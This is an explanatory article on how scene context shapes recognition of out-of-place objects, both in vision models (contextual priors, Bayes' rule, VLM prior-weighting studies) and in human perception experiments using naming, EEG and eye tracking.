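# How scene context misleads vision models about rare, out-of-place objects and events

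## What a contextual prior is and how it can mislead

People recognise an object partly by its surroundings, and so do the computer systems that label photographs, help steer cars and answer questions about pictures. A small dark shape beside a keyboard, for example, is probably a computer mouse. This usually works because most things appear where we expect them, but it fails when something appears where it does not belong. Psychologists have staged such cases since the 1970s, and computer scientists began studying them later.

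In *ORIC*, a benchmark of objects that do not fit their surroundings, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a picture of an office with a train in it. The model found the mouse but missed the train, although the train was prominent.

In an image of a train in an office, the scene context is everything other than the train, such as the desk, the walls and the mouse. The contextual prior is how probable a train is in an office, before anyone examines the patch of the image where the train sits. The local evidence is what that patch shows. A train is incongruent with an office and congruent with a station. A model makes a miss when it fails to report a train that is there, and a false alarm when it reports one that is not, which is called "object hallucination" in work on models that answer in text.

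### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far evidence should move a probability, comes down to one multiplication when the probabilities are in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The scene sets the prior odds. If there is one office with a train for every 10,000 without, the prior odds of a train are 1 to 10,000. The patch supplies the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a patch like this one occurs when a train is there than when it is not. If that ratio is 1,000, multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 10, so the probability of a train is one in eleven, about 9%. If the same patch appears in a picture of a station platform where a train is present half the time, the prior odds are even, the product is 1,000 to 1, and the probability is 99.9%.

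These figures are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the patch is equally strong evidence of a train in both places. This is a simplification, because a train-like patch in an office could come from a poster. Still, a recogniser that answers "no train" in the office is judging the odds correctly, even though it is wrong about this picture.

### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

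An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a label from a fixed list, with a score. Its training examples usually don't mark which pixels the label refers to, so the classifier can learn to associate the background with the label too.

An object detector returns boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. Older detectors slid a small window across the image and judged each patch without using most of the scene. Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors accept object names as text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of objects.

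A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. In most VLMs, a network called an image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. The language model adds its own expectations, learned largely from text, to whatever the scene suggests.

### Why a recogniser should learn the scene

Researchers agreed that context helps object detection long before they had a good way to formalise it, and Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Statistical Context Priming for Object Detection*, still called that problem largely open. Most attempts defined an object's context by the other objects around it, which is circular because a system must find the keyboard before it can use it as a clue to the mouse. Torralba (2003), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, avoided this by correlating simple statistics of the entire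 image with the objects it contains. The scheme uses those statistics to estimate which objects are likely to be present, where to look for them and how large they should appear. This is a contextual prior in the strict sense, because the system computes it without looking for the object.

In *The role of context in object recognition*, a review of evidence from psychology and computer vision, Oliva and Torralba (2007) wrote that objects vary together with scenes, and that the scene's influence is clearest when the object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. They illustrate this with a blurred street in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian, although the pedestrian is the same shape as the car, rotated 90 degrees. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that in low-resolution images, people who saw only the context of a hidden object named it about as accurately as people could from its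 appearance alone.

False alarms also add up when a machine looks for many kinds of object. Suppose a detector for one kind of object raises a false alarm once in every ten images. A thousand such detectors, one for each kind of object, would produce an average of a hundred false alarms per image. Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2010), in *Using the Forest to See the Trees*, used this calculation to argue that detectors need a prior, and then built one. They divided the image into a four-by-four grid and measured how strongly edges of six orientations and four sizes appeared in each cell, which gives 384 numbers. The system used these numbers to estimate the type of scene, looked up how many cars such scenes usually contain, and combined that with the scores of a sliding-window car detector.

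On 2,688 photographs, half for training and half for testing, the detector combined with scene context clearly outperformed the detector alone. In the task of locating cars, context improved the results by removing detections in unlikely places. This raised precision (the share of reported cars that were real) but not recall (the share of real cars that the system found). The detector missed about 70% of the cars, mostly because something stood in front of them, and even giving the system the true scene type did not help it find them.

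Even in ordinary scenes, context can help remove only some false detections. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, a 2017 analysis of relations between objects, found that context can help identify background mistaken for an object, but mostly cannot help distinguish a correct box from a badly placed one around the same object. Raising the scores of detections in favourable surroundings therefore also raises the scores of badly placed boxes.

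Training for average accuracy is enough to produce the same policy without a hand-built prior. Suppose a million offices have no train and a hundred do, the same odds as before. The train-like patch appears in 90 of the hundred and in 900 of the million, where a poster or a row of lockers produces it. Those rates, 90% and 0.09%, give the same likelihood ratio of 1,000. A system that answers "train" whenever the patch appears makes 910 mistakes, 900 of them false alarms, while one that never answers "train" in an office makes 100. Training will favour the second system, which scores 99.99% but misses every train.

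A model that follows the contextual odds is working correctly by the standard of average accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the same odds call for a different answer. The system built by Torralba and colleagues switches off every detection of a class when the scene statistics strongly indicate that the class is absent. They conceded that this may remove an out-of-context object unless the local signal is strong enough.

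### Three causes of error

A missed train can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ with them. Logarithms make this easier to see, because they turn the multiplication into a sum. In powers of ten, prior odds of 1 to 10,000 are −4 and evidence of 1,000 to 1 is +3. The total is −1, which is odds of 1 to 10. Now let each term carry a weight:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + v × log likelihood ratio

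Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. Here is the office train under different weights:

| Case | Evidence for a train | Sum | Probability of a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior, weak evidence (w = 1, v = 1) | 1,000 to 1 | −4 + 3 = −1 | 9% |
| Correct prior, strong evidence (w = 1, v = 1) | 100,000 to 1 | −4 + 5 = +1 | 91% |
| Overweighted prior (w = 1.5, v = 1) | 100,000 to 1 | −6 + 5 = −1 | 9% |
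| Unread evidence (w = 1, v = 0) | 100,000 to 1 | −4 + 0 = −4 | 0.01% |

If the prior is correct and the evidence is weak, any human or machine recogniser that chooses the most probable answer will fail to recognise the train. Retraining can't fix this without adding false alarms elsewhere. Better evidence can help, such as a closer view, a sharper camera or a second photograph.

An overweighted prior influences the judgement more than the true frequencies justify. In the table, it makes the system miss the object again, even though the evidence should have been enough to detect it. A mistaken belief about frequencies has the same effect. A system with both weights at 1 that estimated that trains occur in one office in a million would also start from −6 and end at 9%.

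Unread evidence is information in the object's patch that the model does not use in its judgement. The model then answers from the prior alone, so a clearer picture of the train would not change the answer.

Researchers can't tell from a yes-or-no answer whether a system overweights its prior or underweights the evidence. The sign of the sum depends on the ratio of w to v, so doubling one has the same effect on the answer as halving the other. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary the evidence and measure how a graded output changes.

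In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four VLMs a question together with a text passage and an image that supported different answers. They scrambled the text and blurred the image to varying degrees, and measured each model's log-odds from the text alone, the image alone and the question alone (the prior). A weighted sum of these log-odds accounted for 69 to 86% of the variance in the combined answer, depending on the model. When they let the weight on the prior vary, it came out close to 1 in three models and at 0.53 to 0.66 in the fourth, Qwen3.5, so none clearly overweighted its own prior. However, the conflict was between text and image, and a weight of 1 on a model's own expectations does not show that those expectations match the world.

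Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested cases closer to the office train, using pictures that contradict what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder where a parrot usually sits. They defined the prior as the model's preference when it had no image. In ten of eleven open VLMs, a clearer image and a weaker prior each reliably made the image's answer more likely, and the two effects added in log-odds, as in the equation. Together they explained only 3 to 10% of the variation that a perfect predictor would capture, so the equation shows which way each factor shifts the answer but poorly predicts the answer for any single picture.

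To show that a model overweights a prior, we need a standard for how much weight the prior should get. The simplest way to set one is to tell the model the frequency. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a test on models that classify texts. When the models had been trained only to predict text, they adjusted their answers too little to a base rate given in the prompt. After assistant training, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 adjusted too much, while OLMo 3 Think still adjusted too little. Some of the excess may be a matter of scale, because the assistant-trained models gave more extreme log-odds to everything, including the texts, and a prior is overweighted only relative to the weight on the evidence.

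One way to test whether a model uses visual evidence is to degrade that evidence and see whether the output changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image that each question was about. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the models' probabilities for the next word barely moved on 40 to 97% of the samples. The image encoders had still registered the blur. On a set of these samples, a simple classifier reading each model's encoder told blurred from clean images with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the model's top answer changed on only 2 to 11%. The evidence seems to get lost between the encoder and the answer. However, an unchanged answer may well be correct when the surroundings are enough to answer the question, and on one of the benchmarks Qwen3-VL made fewer mistakes on the samples where it was least sensitive to the blur.

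A model can also detect the visual evidence and still answer from its prior. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual images, which are altered to contradict common knowledge, such as a picture of a blue banana. In most of the ten VLMs they studied, the internal difference between the blue banana and a yellow one was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". This prior concerns an object rather than a scene, but the pattern fits an overweighted prior better than a failure to see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes similar behavior in newer leading models, including GPT-6 Astra. In some traces, a model detects a misspelled word and then reports the correct spelling. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

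### Three senses of "rare"

Some things are rare everywhere. A pangolin is unlikely in an office, a station or a street, so the choice of scene has little effect on how hard it is for a model to recognize.

A train is a common object that is rare only in this scene. The contextual prior is harmful here because the same system would have named the train without trouble at a platform. Judging what is rare in a scene is difficult. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, pointed out that experimenters had mostly relied on intuition, which tracks what is plausible more than what is probable. One well-known experiment used a sand castle as the object that belongs on a beach, yet most beaches have no sand castle. Greene instead counted 48,167 hand-labelled objects in 3,499 photographs.

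An object missing from a system's training data is not necessarily rare in the world. A new kind of vehicle may be common on the streets but absent from photographs taken before it existed. The system then lacks both the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule, because it has no frequency for the object and has never learned what it looks like.

A combination can also be missing from the training images, which may include plenty of trains and plenty of offices but never a train in an office. Torralba and colleagues estimated how many objects each type of scene holds by simple counting, which gives a pairing that never occurred a probability of zero, and it stays zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A larger collection does not easily fix this. Even if all 3,499 of Greene's photographs showed offices, there would be only about a 30% chance that any of them contained an object that appears in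 one office photograph in 10,000. A collection of that size is too small to distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 10 million. If the likelihood ratio favors a train by 100,000 to 1, the probability of a train is 91% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower.

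## How scene context helps and biases human recognition

*Scene Perception* (Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz, 1982) tested whether an object is harder to see when it is somewhere it rarely appears, like a fire hydrant in a kitchen.

They proposed that an ordinary scene obeys five relations between an object and its surroundings. Objects rest on surfaces (support) and block the view of whatever is behind them (interposition). They appear in some kinds of scene and not in others (probability), in typical places within those scenes (position), and at a familiar size compared with the things around them (size). A viewer could check support and interposition without knowing what the object is. The other three relations depend on its identity, because nobody can tell that a hydrant is too big without knowing it is one. The contextual prior of a train in an office is an example of probability.

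### When an object breaks a relation

Ninety-six students looked at 247 drawn scenes. On each trial, a student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second look. A pattern of random lines then replaced the scene, with a dot where one of the objects had been. The student said "yes" if the named object had been at the dot and "no" otherwise.

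The students missed 45.0% of the objects that broke at least one relation and 24.9% of those that broke none. Some of that gap came from which objects were shown and how small, camouflaged or far from the centre they were. Correcting for these differences reduced the gap to 12.6 percentage points.

A higher miss rate doesn't prove that people see less, because someone who says "no" to everything misses every object. Researchers therefore combine the hit rate (the share of present objects that people report) with the false-alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity called d′, or "d prime":

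d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who says "yes" to 84% of the objects that are present and to 16% of those that are absent has a d′ of about 2. Someone who says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0, whether they say it 10% or 90% of the time. Psychologists call a general tendency to give one answer "response bias".

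Biederman and colleagues calculated these sensitivities, with the same corrections:

| Relation broken | Example | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | A hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| Interposition | The building behind shows through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| Probability | The hydrant is in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | The hydrant floats in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | The hydrant stands on a mailbox in the street | 1.05 |
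| Size | The hydrant is larger than a building | 0.61 |

Putting an object in the wrong kind of scene interfered less with identification than putting it in the wrong place in the right scene or showing it at the wrong size. This was unexpected under a common theory of the time, in which the visual system works out surfaces and depth, then identifies the objects, and only then registers whether they belong together. Under that theory, a wrong size or position would register too late to interfere with identification.

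Students detected the other objects in the scene, such as an ordinary hydrant on the pavement, just as well when a giant sofa floated above the street, so the sofa had not stopped them from recognising the street. Biederman and colleagues concluded that the students' expectations about the street had made the sofa itself harder to detect, or at least had not helped them detect it.

In a second experiment, 48 people knew beforehand which object to judge and where it would appear, and only had to say whether anything was wrong with it. After the same 150 milliseconds, they detected 88% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the normal objects. People can evidently detect a violation in a single glance if they know where to look.

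In an earlier experiment, Palmer (1975) showed people a scene, then briefly showed them a drawing of an object to name. They were right most often after a congruent scene, less often after no scene, and least often after an incongruent one. The scene also affected how often they mistook the object for another that looked like it. Their confidence depended on how closely the object they named resembled the one in the drawing, and hardly at all on the scene.

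The results fitted the psychologist John Morton's earlier model of word recognition. In this model, each word a person knows has a counter that collects evidence from the senses and from context, and the word becomes available once the count passes a threshold. Context and local evidence are added together, much as the prior and the likelihood ratio are in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule.

### The guessing objection

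Someone who reads "sofa" and then glimpses a living room may say a sofa was there without having seen one. In 1998 Hollingworth and Henderson argued that such guessing had produced much of the context effect reported in early studies.

Biederman and colleagues had considered a related possibility, that students said "no" whenever something looked wrong at the dot. This would have made students miss more incongruent objects, but also make fewer false alarms in those cases. They made slightly more, by 2.7 percentage points. This result answers the worry about the object at the dot, but Hollingworth and Henderson were concerned about the name that students read before the scene appeared.

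The original data showed signs of such a bias. Students made fewer false alarms when the name was improbable in the scene, such as "truck" shown before a kitchen. How often people detect a truck in a kitchen should therefore be compared with how often they say "yes" to "truck" when the kitchen has no truck. Biederman and colleagues instead averaged false alarms over all the names, and the name suited the scene on 70% of the trials where "no" was correct.

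Invented numbers show what this does. Suppose people see congruent and incongruent objects equally well, but are readier to say "yes" when the name fits:

| Named object | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ with its own false alarms | d′ with pooled false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Incongruent | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

When each row uses its own false-alarm rate, sensitivity is the same in both. The average of the two rates is 33%, for which z is −0.44. Using that average for both rows makes people look more than three times as sensitive to congruent objects as to incongruent ones, although the only real difference is how willing they are to say "yes".

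Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found the original advantage for congruent objects when they pooled the false alarms, but not when they separated them. They also ran a test in which people saw a scene without being given an object's name first, then chose which of two objects had been in it. Either both objects fitted the scene or neither did, so knowing the scene could not help people choose. Hollingworth and Henderson again found no advantage and concluded that people identify objects independently of what they know about scenes.

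The objection is strong for probability but weaker for the other relations. A hydrant suits a street whether it is the normal size or larger than a building, so reading "fire hydrant" should create the same bias in both cases. Yet sensitivity was lowest for objects of the wrong size.

### Asking people to name what they saw

Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter avoided the problem of the suggestive name by giving viewers no name. They published the experiments in 2004, and *Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes them in full. They pasted one prominent object into each of 28 colour photographs. For example, they put a sofa in a living room and a zebra on an African plain, then swapped the two objects for the incongruent versions. Twelve people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled image, and typed the name of the object. No one saw the same object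 or background twice.

Participants named 82% of the objects correctly on backgrounds where the objects belonged and 68% on backgrounds where they did not. The objects also affected how well people recognized the backgrounds. Another twelve people, asked to name the background, got 70% right when the object belonged there and 54% when it did not.

A person who saw only the living room could still type "sofa" and be right on a congruent trial. The same guess would be wrong if the object were a zebra, and this kind of mistake happened once in 168 incongruent trials. Davenport and Potter subtracted one correct congruent answer for each such mistake, so guessing alone can't explain the result.

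The correction does not account for guesses that people reason out from the scene afterwards. For example, a person might make out a white blob in an arctic scene and conclude that it was probably an igloo. To test this, Davenport showed 16 people the object and the empty scene separately, for 80 milliseconds each and half a second apart. If people were reasoning from the scene afterwards, a congruent scene should still have helped, but participants named 64% of the objects on congruent trials and 63% on incongruent ones. The advantage returned when another group saw the objects inside the scenes.

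This counts against deliberate reasoning, but not decisively. Palmer's participants did benefit from a scene shown before the object. Davenport's participants may have taken in too little of the scene to use it, since people in the earlier experiments could name only 68% of backgrounds shown alone for 80 milliseconds.

Davenport also criticised the two-choice test. Someone who saw only "some sort of bird-like object" can pick a chicken over a pig without having recognised a chicken, so the test may miss a difference that naming would reveal. Hollingworth and Henderson had also shown the same drawings repeatedly, and whenever a scene contained an incongruent object, they asked about it. Participants could therefore have learned to look for incongruent objects.

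Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) replicated the naming result in *The influence of scene context on object recognition is independent of attentional focus*. They showed the original 28 pictures to twelve people, who answered in Italian. The participants correctly named 77.4% of the objects on congruent backgrounds and 56.0% on incongruent ones.

In these pictures, however, a congruent background could resemble its object in ways unrelated to meaning, as when the colours of a priest's robes matched the church behind him. Munneke and colleagues therefore made 56 new greyscale pictures and paired objects of similar shape, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. Accuracy was 63.0% on congruent backgrounds and 49.7% on incongruent ones. The gap was smaller than with the original pictures, but resemblance in colour or shape could no longer explain it.

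### Where context acts

Leroy, Faure and Spotorno (2020), in *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects*, compared three explanations of the effect:

- **Context changes perception.** Recognising a living room helps the visual system separate a sofa from its background and extract its features, before identification begins.
- **Context changes matching to memory.** The visual system describes the object equally well in any scene, but needs less evidence to match the description to "sofa" when the scene makes a sofa likely.
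- **Context changes only the response.** People identify the object without help from the scene, and the scene influences what they answer when they are unsure. This is Hollingworth and Henderson's view.

Sensitivity (d′) does little to distinguish between the last two. In Bayes' rule, the scene changes only the prior, which makes a viewer readier to say "yes" in one scene than in another but leaves d′ unchanged. When the viewer must choose between two objects that are equally likely in the scene, the priors cancel. A viewer who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would therefore have produced Hollingworth and Henderson's null results. Those results count against the idea that context sharpens the view of an object, but not against the idea that it lowers the amount of evidence needed to recognize one.

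Davenport favoured a Bayesian explanation, in which perception itself is biased towards probable objects, without any conscious strategy. On this account, people need more evidence to recognise an igloo on a farm than to recognise a pig there. The naming task can reveal this bias because people choose among all the objects they know, and the scene makes some of them more probable.

Leroy and colleagues tried to separate perception from matching by taking the object out of the scene. If context works by helping the visual system pick an object out of its background, the effect should vanish when the object and scene are in different pictures. Participants named both the object and the scene, which appeared either in one picture or simultaneously in two pictures on opposite sides of the screen. They were right on 65% of congruent trials and 46% of incongruent ones with one picture, compared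 with 65% and 52% with two.

The gap shrank from 19 to 13 points, so most of the effect remained, which favours the explanation based on matching to memory. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.076), but the experiment was too small to show that sharing a picture makes no difference.

*Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports the more surprising result that people perceived objects less well when they fitted the scene. In two online experiments with 300 people in total, participants were slower to detect changes involving such objects and less accurate at telling them apart. The accuracy test was designed to exclude response bias. The experiments tested a prediction of "predictive processing", a theory in which the brain responds mainly to differences between what it expects and what arrives, so an expected object receives less processing.

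This result may be consistent with the naming studies. A viewer may need less evidence to call something a sofa in a living room and, for the same reason, take in less of its detail. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a congruent scene sharpens perception.

### Which parts of a scene matter

A kitchen's layout, objects and materials could each affect how people recognise something in it. Neighbouring objects clearly contribute. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their usual positions relative to each other. Davenport (2007) found that people named two objects in a scene more accurately when both belonged in the same setting, whether or not they suited the background.

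Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021), in *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, tested whether materials alone affect how people recognise objects. For example, they placed a perfume bottle (congruent) or a pinecone (incongruent) over a photograph of a bathroom, a close-up of bathroom tiles, or a scrambled version of the tiles that kept only the colours. People named congruent objects more accurately than incongruent ones on the scenes (p = 0.003). The difference was in the same direction on the materials but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), and there was no difference on the scrambled versions. Incongruent objects produced brain responses of similar size on scenes and on materials, so tiles alone probably create some expectation of a bathroom.

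The background can influence people even when they don't attend to it. Before each picture, Munneke and colleagues marked a location, which matched the object's true location two times out of three. A correct mark improved naming, but the advantage of a congruent scene did not depend on whether the mark was correct. Across all trials, accuracy was 52.6% on congruent backgrounds and 46.4% on incongruent ones.

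If people recognize objects better in congruent scenes than in incongruent ones, the right scene may help, the wrong scene may hurt, or both. The answer depends on what researchers use as a neutral background. Davenport and Potter found that people named 91% of objects correctly on plain white, more than on either kind of scene, but an object on white also has an unusually clear outline. Lauer and colleagues used scrambled materials as the background instead, and found that incongruent scenes made naming worse while congruent scenes made it no better. An earlier experiment from the same group used scrambled scenes and found that congruent scenes helped and incongruent scenes hurt. The harm to out-of-place objects is the more consistent finding.

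Scene context also affects how people perceive an object's details. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, tested how precisely people perceive an object's state, such as how far a laptop is open. Participants saw a scene, then the same scene with the object briefly in it, and afterwards adjusted a picture of the object through 20 steps until it matched what they had seen. The background was a congruent scene, an incongruent scene, or a neutral blend of the two. Participants could not guess the object's state from the scene, since a living room gives no clue to how far a laptop is open.

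The first experiment showed no reliable difference, possibly because participants saw each object twice and learned what it looked like. In combined data from 116 people seeing each object for the first time, errors were larger in incongruent scenes than on the neutral background, while congruent scenes again brought no benefit. The effect was very small, with scene type explaining about 0.2% of the variation in errors. Its direction also conflicts with *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects*, so it remains unclear how context affects the perception of detail.

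Participants' own ratings of how well an object fitted its scene predicted their errors better than the experimenters' categories did, but explained only 0.6% of the variation. Markov and Võ suggest that the ratings reflect each person's experience of where things belong. But participants gave the ratings after seeing the object, so a poor view could have lowered both the rating and the accuracy.

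Personal experience also matters when judging whether people overweight their priors. The sand castle that Greene objected to comes from Davenport and Potter's list of congruent objects, and the other studies here also paired objects with scenes by plausibility. Researchers who don't know how often a participant has seen a given object in a given scene can show that the scene changes the participant's answer, but not whether it changes it too much.

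## How people recover when an object is out of place, and when they fail

When people see a picture only briefly, they name out-of-place objects less accurately, and Lauer and colleagues found that they are also less confident about them. Outside the laboratory, people can usually keep looking. They may then notice that something is odd, work out what it is, or both. For example, someone can sense that the thing beside the sink doesn't belong there before recognising it as a shoe. Most brain and eye measurements can't distinguish noticing that an object is odd from identifying it.

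### The first half-second

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes at the scalp as brain cells respond. An object that does not fit its scene typically produces a more negative voltage than one that does, first from about 250 to 350 milliseconds after the object appears and then from about 350 to 600. Researchers call these responses the N300 and the N400, after their negative voltage and approximate timing. A word that does not fit its sentence also produces an N400.

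The brain can register a mismatch between an object and its scene even when the scene is unrecognisable. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* (2018) reports N300 and N400 effects for objects on textures that imitate a scene's visual statistics without its layout. The N300 effect was about half as large on textures as on real scenes, and the N400 effect about four-fifths as large. Backgrounds that kept only the scene's colours produced neither effect. Participants only had to spot repeated pictures, so the effects show that their brains registered a mismatch, but not that they identified the object.

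Researchers had taken the N300 as evidence that incongruent objects are harder to identify, but Truman and Mudrik (2018) pointed out in *Are incongruent objects harder to identify?* that nobody had tested this directly. They compared the brain's response to intact objects with its response to scrambled ones, which should differ once identification is under way. The difference appeared during the N300 period in congruent scenes but not until the N400 period in incongruent ones, which suggested that incongruence had delayed identification.

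In *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context*, Krugliak, Draschkow and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about the timing. They reanalysed EEG recordings from 40 people, using lists of features that describe each object, such as "has wheels" for a car. When the brain is processing an object's meaning, objects that share many features should produce similar patterns of activity. The researchers checked for this every five milliseconds.

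For both congruent and incongruent objects, patterns of brain activity began to reflect the object's meaning at about 150 milliseconds. This lasted until about 235 milliseconds for congruent objects and about 360 for incongruent ones, and happened again for incongruent objects from about 620 to 765. Krugliak and colleagues concluded that the brain starts processing the meaning of both at the same time but takes longer over incongruent objects. The evidence for the extra processing is stronger than the evidence for the shared start, because the early result for congruent objects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

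The results may conflict because participants got different amounts of help. In the recordings that Krugliak and colleagues used, participants saw the scene for about a second before the object appeared, and a dot marked where it would be. This help could have removed a delay that occurs when people see the scene and the object together.

*Contextual expectations in the real-world modulate low-frequency neural oscillations* (2025) reports that, in real surroundings, there was no N300 or N400 difference at the central electrodes, where laboratory studies usually find one. A search across all the electrodes found a difference in the N400 period, at the left front and the back of the head.

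### Feedback and backward masking

Visual signals travel from early areas of the brain, which respond to features such as edges, to later areas that respond to whole objects. This first pass takes roughly 150 milliseconds. "Recurrent processing" includes both feedback, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and the exchange of signals between cells within an area.

Researchers test for recurrent processing with backward masking, in which they show a picture for perhaps 50 milliseconds and then replace it with a meaningless pattern. The first pass can continue because it is already on its way to later areas, but when feedback returns to the early areas, they are responding to the new pattern. If a mask makes some pictures much harder to recognise but barely affects others, recognising the first group probably depends more on recurrent processing.

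Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) report in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* that earlier studies found masks interfere mainly with recognition under difficult conditions. They gave a similar task to people and to 15 neural networks, using objects that were partly hidden, surrounded by clutter or otherwise hard to see. Networks with recurrent connections did not reproduce human behaviour better than networks without them, and performance depended mostly on a network's size. The recurrence in these networks may be unlike the brain's, so this result doesn't show that people can manage without feedback.

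Groen, Jahfari and colleagues (2018), in *Scene complexity modulates degree of feedback activity during object detection*, looked for feedback in the brain while people judged whether photographs contained an animal. In the most complex scenes, an animal's presence increased activity in early visual cortex. The difference appeared in EEG recordings from about 220 milliseconds, after the first pass of visual processing. People were also less accurate on these scenes when they had to answer quickly.

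Both experiments varied how hard an object was to see. In *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency*, Gu, Krugliak and Clarke (2025) instead varied whether the object belonged in the scene. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Each of 28 people saw a scene for half a second, then a blank screen for one second, and then an object on a white background for 50 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Participants pressed a key to say whether they recognised the object. If they did, they answered a question about it, such as whether it was edible, and rated how likely they would be to find it in that scene.

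People recognised 96% of the objects. Gu and colleagues analysed only the trials in which people recognised the object. In these, people took an average of 606 milliseconds to respond to congruent objects and 627 milliseconds to respond to incongruent ones. Incongruent objects also produced stronger brain rhythms at 6 to 12 cycles per second along the left side of the brain's object-recognition pathway.

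To find the source of this difference, the researchers compared models of how two areas on that pathway influence each other: the anterior temporal lobe, which helps connect objects with their meanings, and a visual area further back. They estimated a 99.5% probability that feedback from the temporal lobe to the visual area was stronger for incongruent objects, and only a 9% probability that signals in the forward direction had changed. When they added a frontal area involved in retrieving knowledge to the models, feedback from that area also increased for incongruent objects. These probabilities depend on the small set of models compared.

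The extra feedback seems to concern what the object is or how it relates to the scene. It can't have been needed to separate the objects from a cluttered background, because they stood alone on white. Of the brain studies here, this one comes closest to showing recovery, because people recognised the incongruent objects and needed only about 20 milliseconds longer.

The evidence from Gu and colleagues still does not show that feedback corrected a mistaken first impression. The rhythms differed most clearly between 500 and 900 milliseconds, but the average participant had responded by 627 milliseconds, so some of the activity may have followed recognition. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate recognising the object from relating it to the scene. They also masked every object. A direct test would compare masked and unmasked displays to see whether masking impairs recognition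 more when the object is incongruent.

### Where people look

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they often have to look directly at an object to identify it. In 1978, Loftus and Mackworth showed people a picture of a farmyard containing either a tractor or an octopus. People looked at the octopus earlier, more often and for longer than at the tractor.

Later studies confirm that people look at incongruent objects for longer, but results are mixed on whether people look at them sooner. *The interplay between gaze and consistency in scene viewing* (Fernandes, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which people looked at incongruent objects earlier than at congruent ones, experiments in which they looked later, and experiments that found no difference. An incongruent object can attract an early look only if the brain registers the incongruity in the blurred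 view at the edge of vision.

The task could explain some of the disagreement. People looking for a named object tend to start where such objects usually are, which helps them find a pan on a stove but not one in a garden. People viewing a picture without a task have less reason to follow such expectations.

Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, tested why people look at odd objects. Twenty people looked freely at photographs of 36 indoor scenes for seven seconds each. Every scene had two versions, such as a bathroom sink with either a hairbrush or a shoe on it, and people looked more at the incongruent object. This may be because incongruent objects are harder to process, or because people learn more about the scene by looking at them.

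If the second explanation is right, people should find the shoe more meaningful than the hairbrush. Pedziwiatr and colleagues asked other people to rate small patches of each photograph, with the whole scene shown beside each patch. The raters found patches with incongruent objects slightly less meaningful. This counts against the second explanation, but the instructions defined "meaningful" as "informative or recognizable". A shoe on a sink could be informative because it is surprising, but still get a low rating because it is harder to recognise.

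Longer looking is good evidence that people registered a mismatch, but it doesn't show whether they recognised the object. They may look longer at a shoe because they can't tell what it is, or because they know what it is and wonder why it is there. The extra time gives them a chance to correct a mistake, but researchers would have to ask them what they saw to find out whether they did.

### Looking straight at a giant toothbrush

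In the experiments by Biederman and colleagues, people were worst at detecting objects of the wrong size, but they had only 150 milliseconds to look. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, gave people one second and let them move their eyes. Sixty people read the name of an object, such as "toothbrush", then searched a computer-generated scene for it. Half of the 42 scenes contained the object.

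In a third of the scenes with the object, the researchers made it three to four times too large for its surroundings but left it in its usual place. They put a giant toothbrush on a bathroom sink, for example. In another third, they enlarged the whole scene, so that the toothbrush was just as big on the screen but the right size for the sink. The remaining third were normal.

People missed giant objects more often than normal-sized ones, by 13 percentage points, and sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.09 to 1.68. Size on the screen was not the problem, because people found the object almost every time when the whole scene was enlarged. Most of the giant objects were also recognisable by themselves. For 30 of the 42, more than 80% of a separate group of 105 people named the object correctly when they saw it on a plain grey background. Searchers still missed 29% of the giant versions of those 30 objects,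 compared with 16% of the normal versions.

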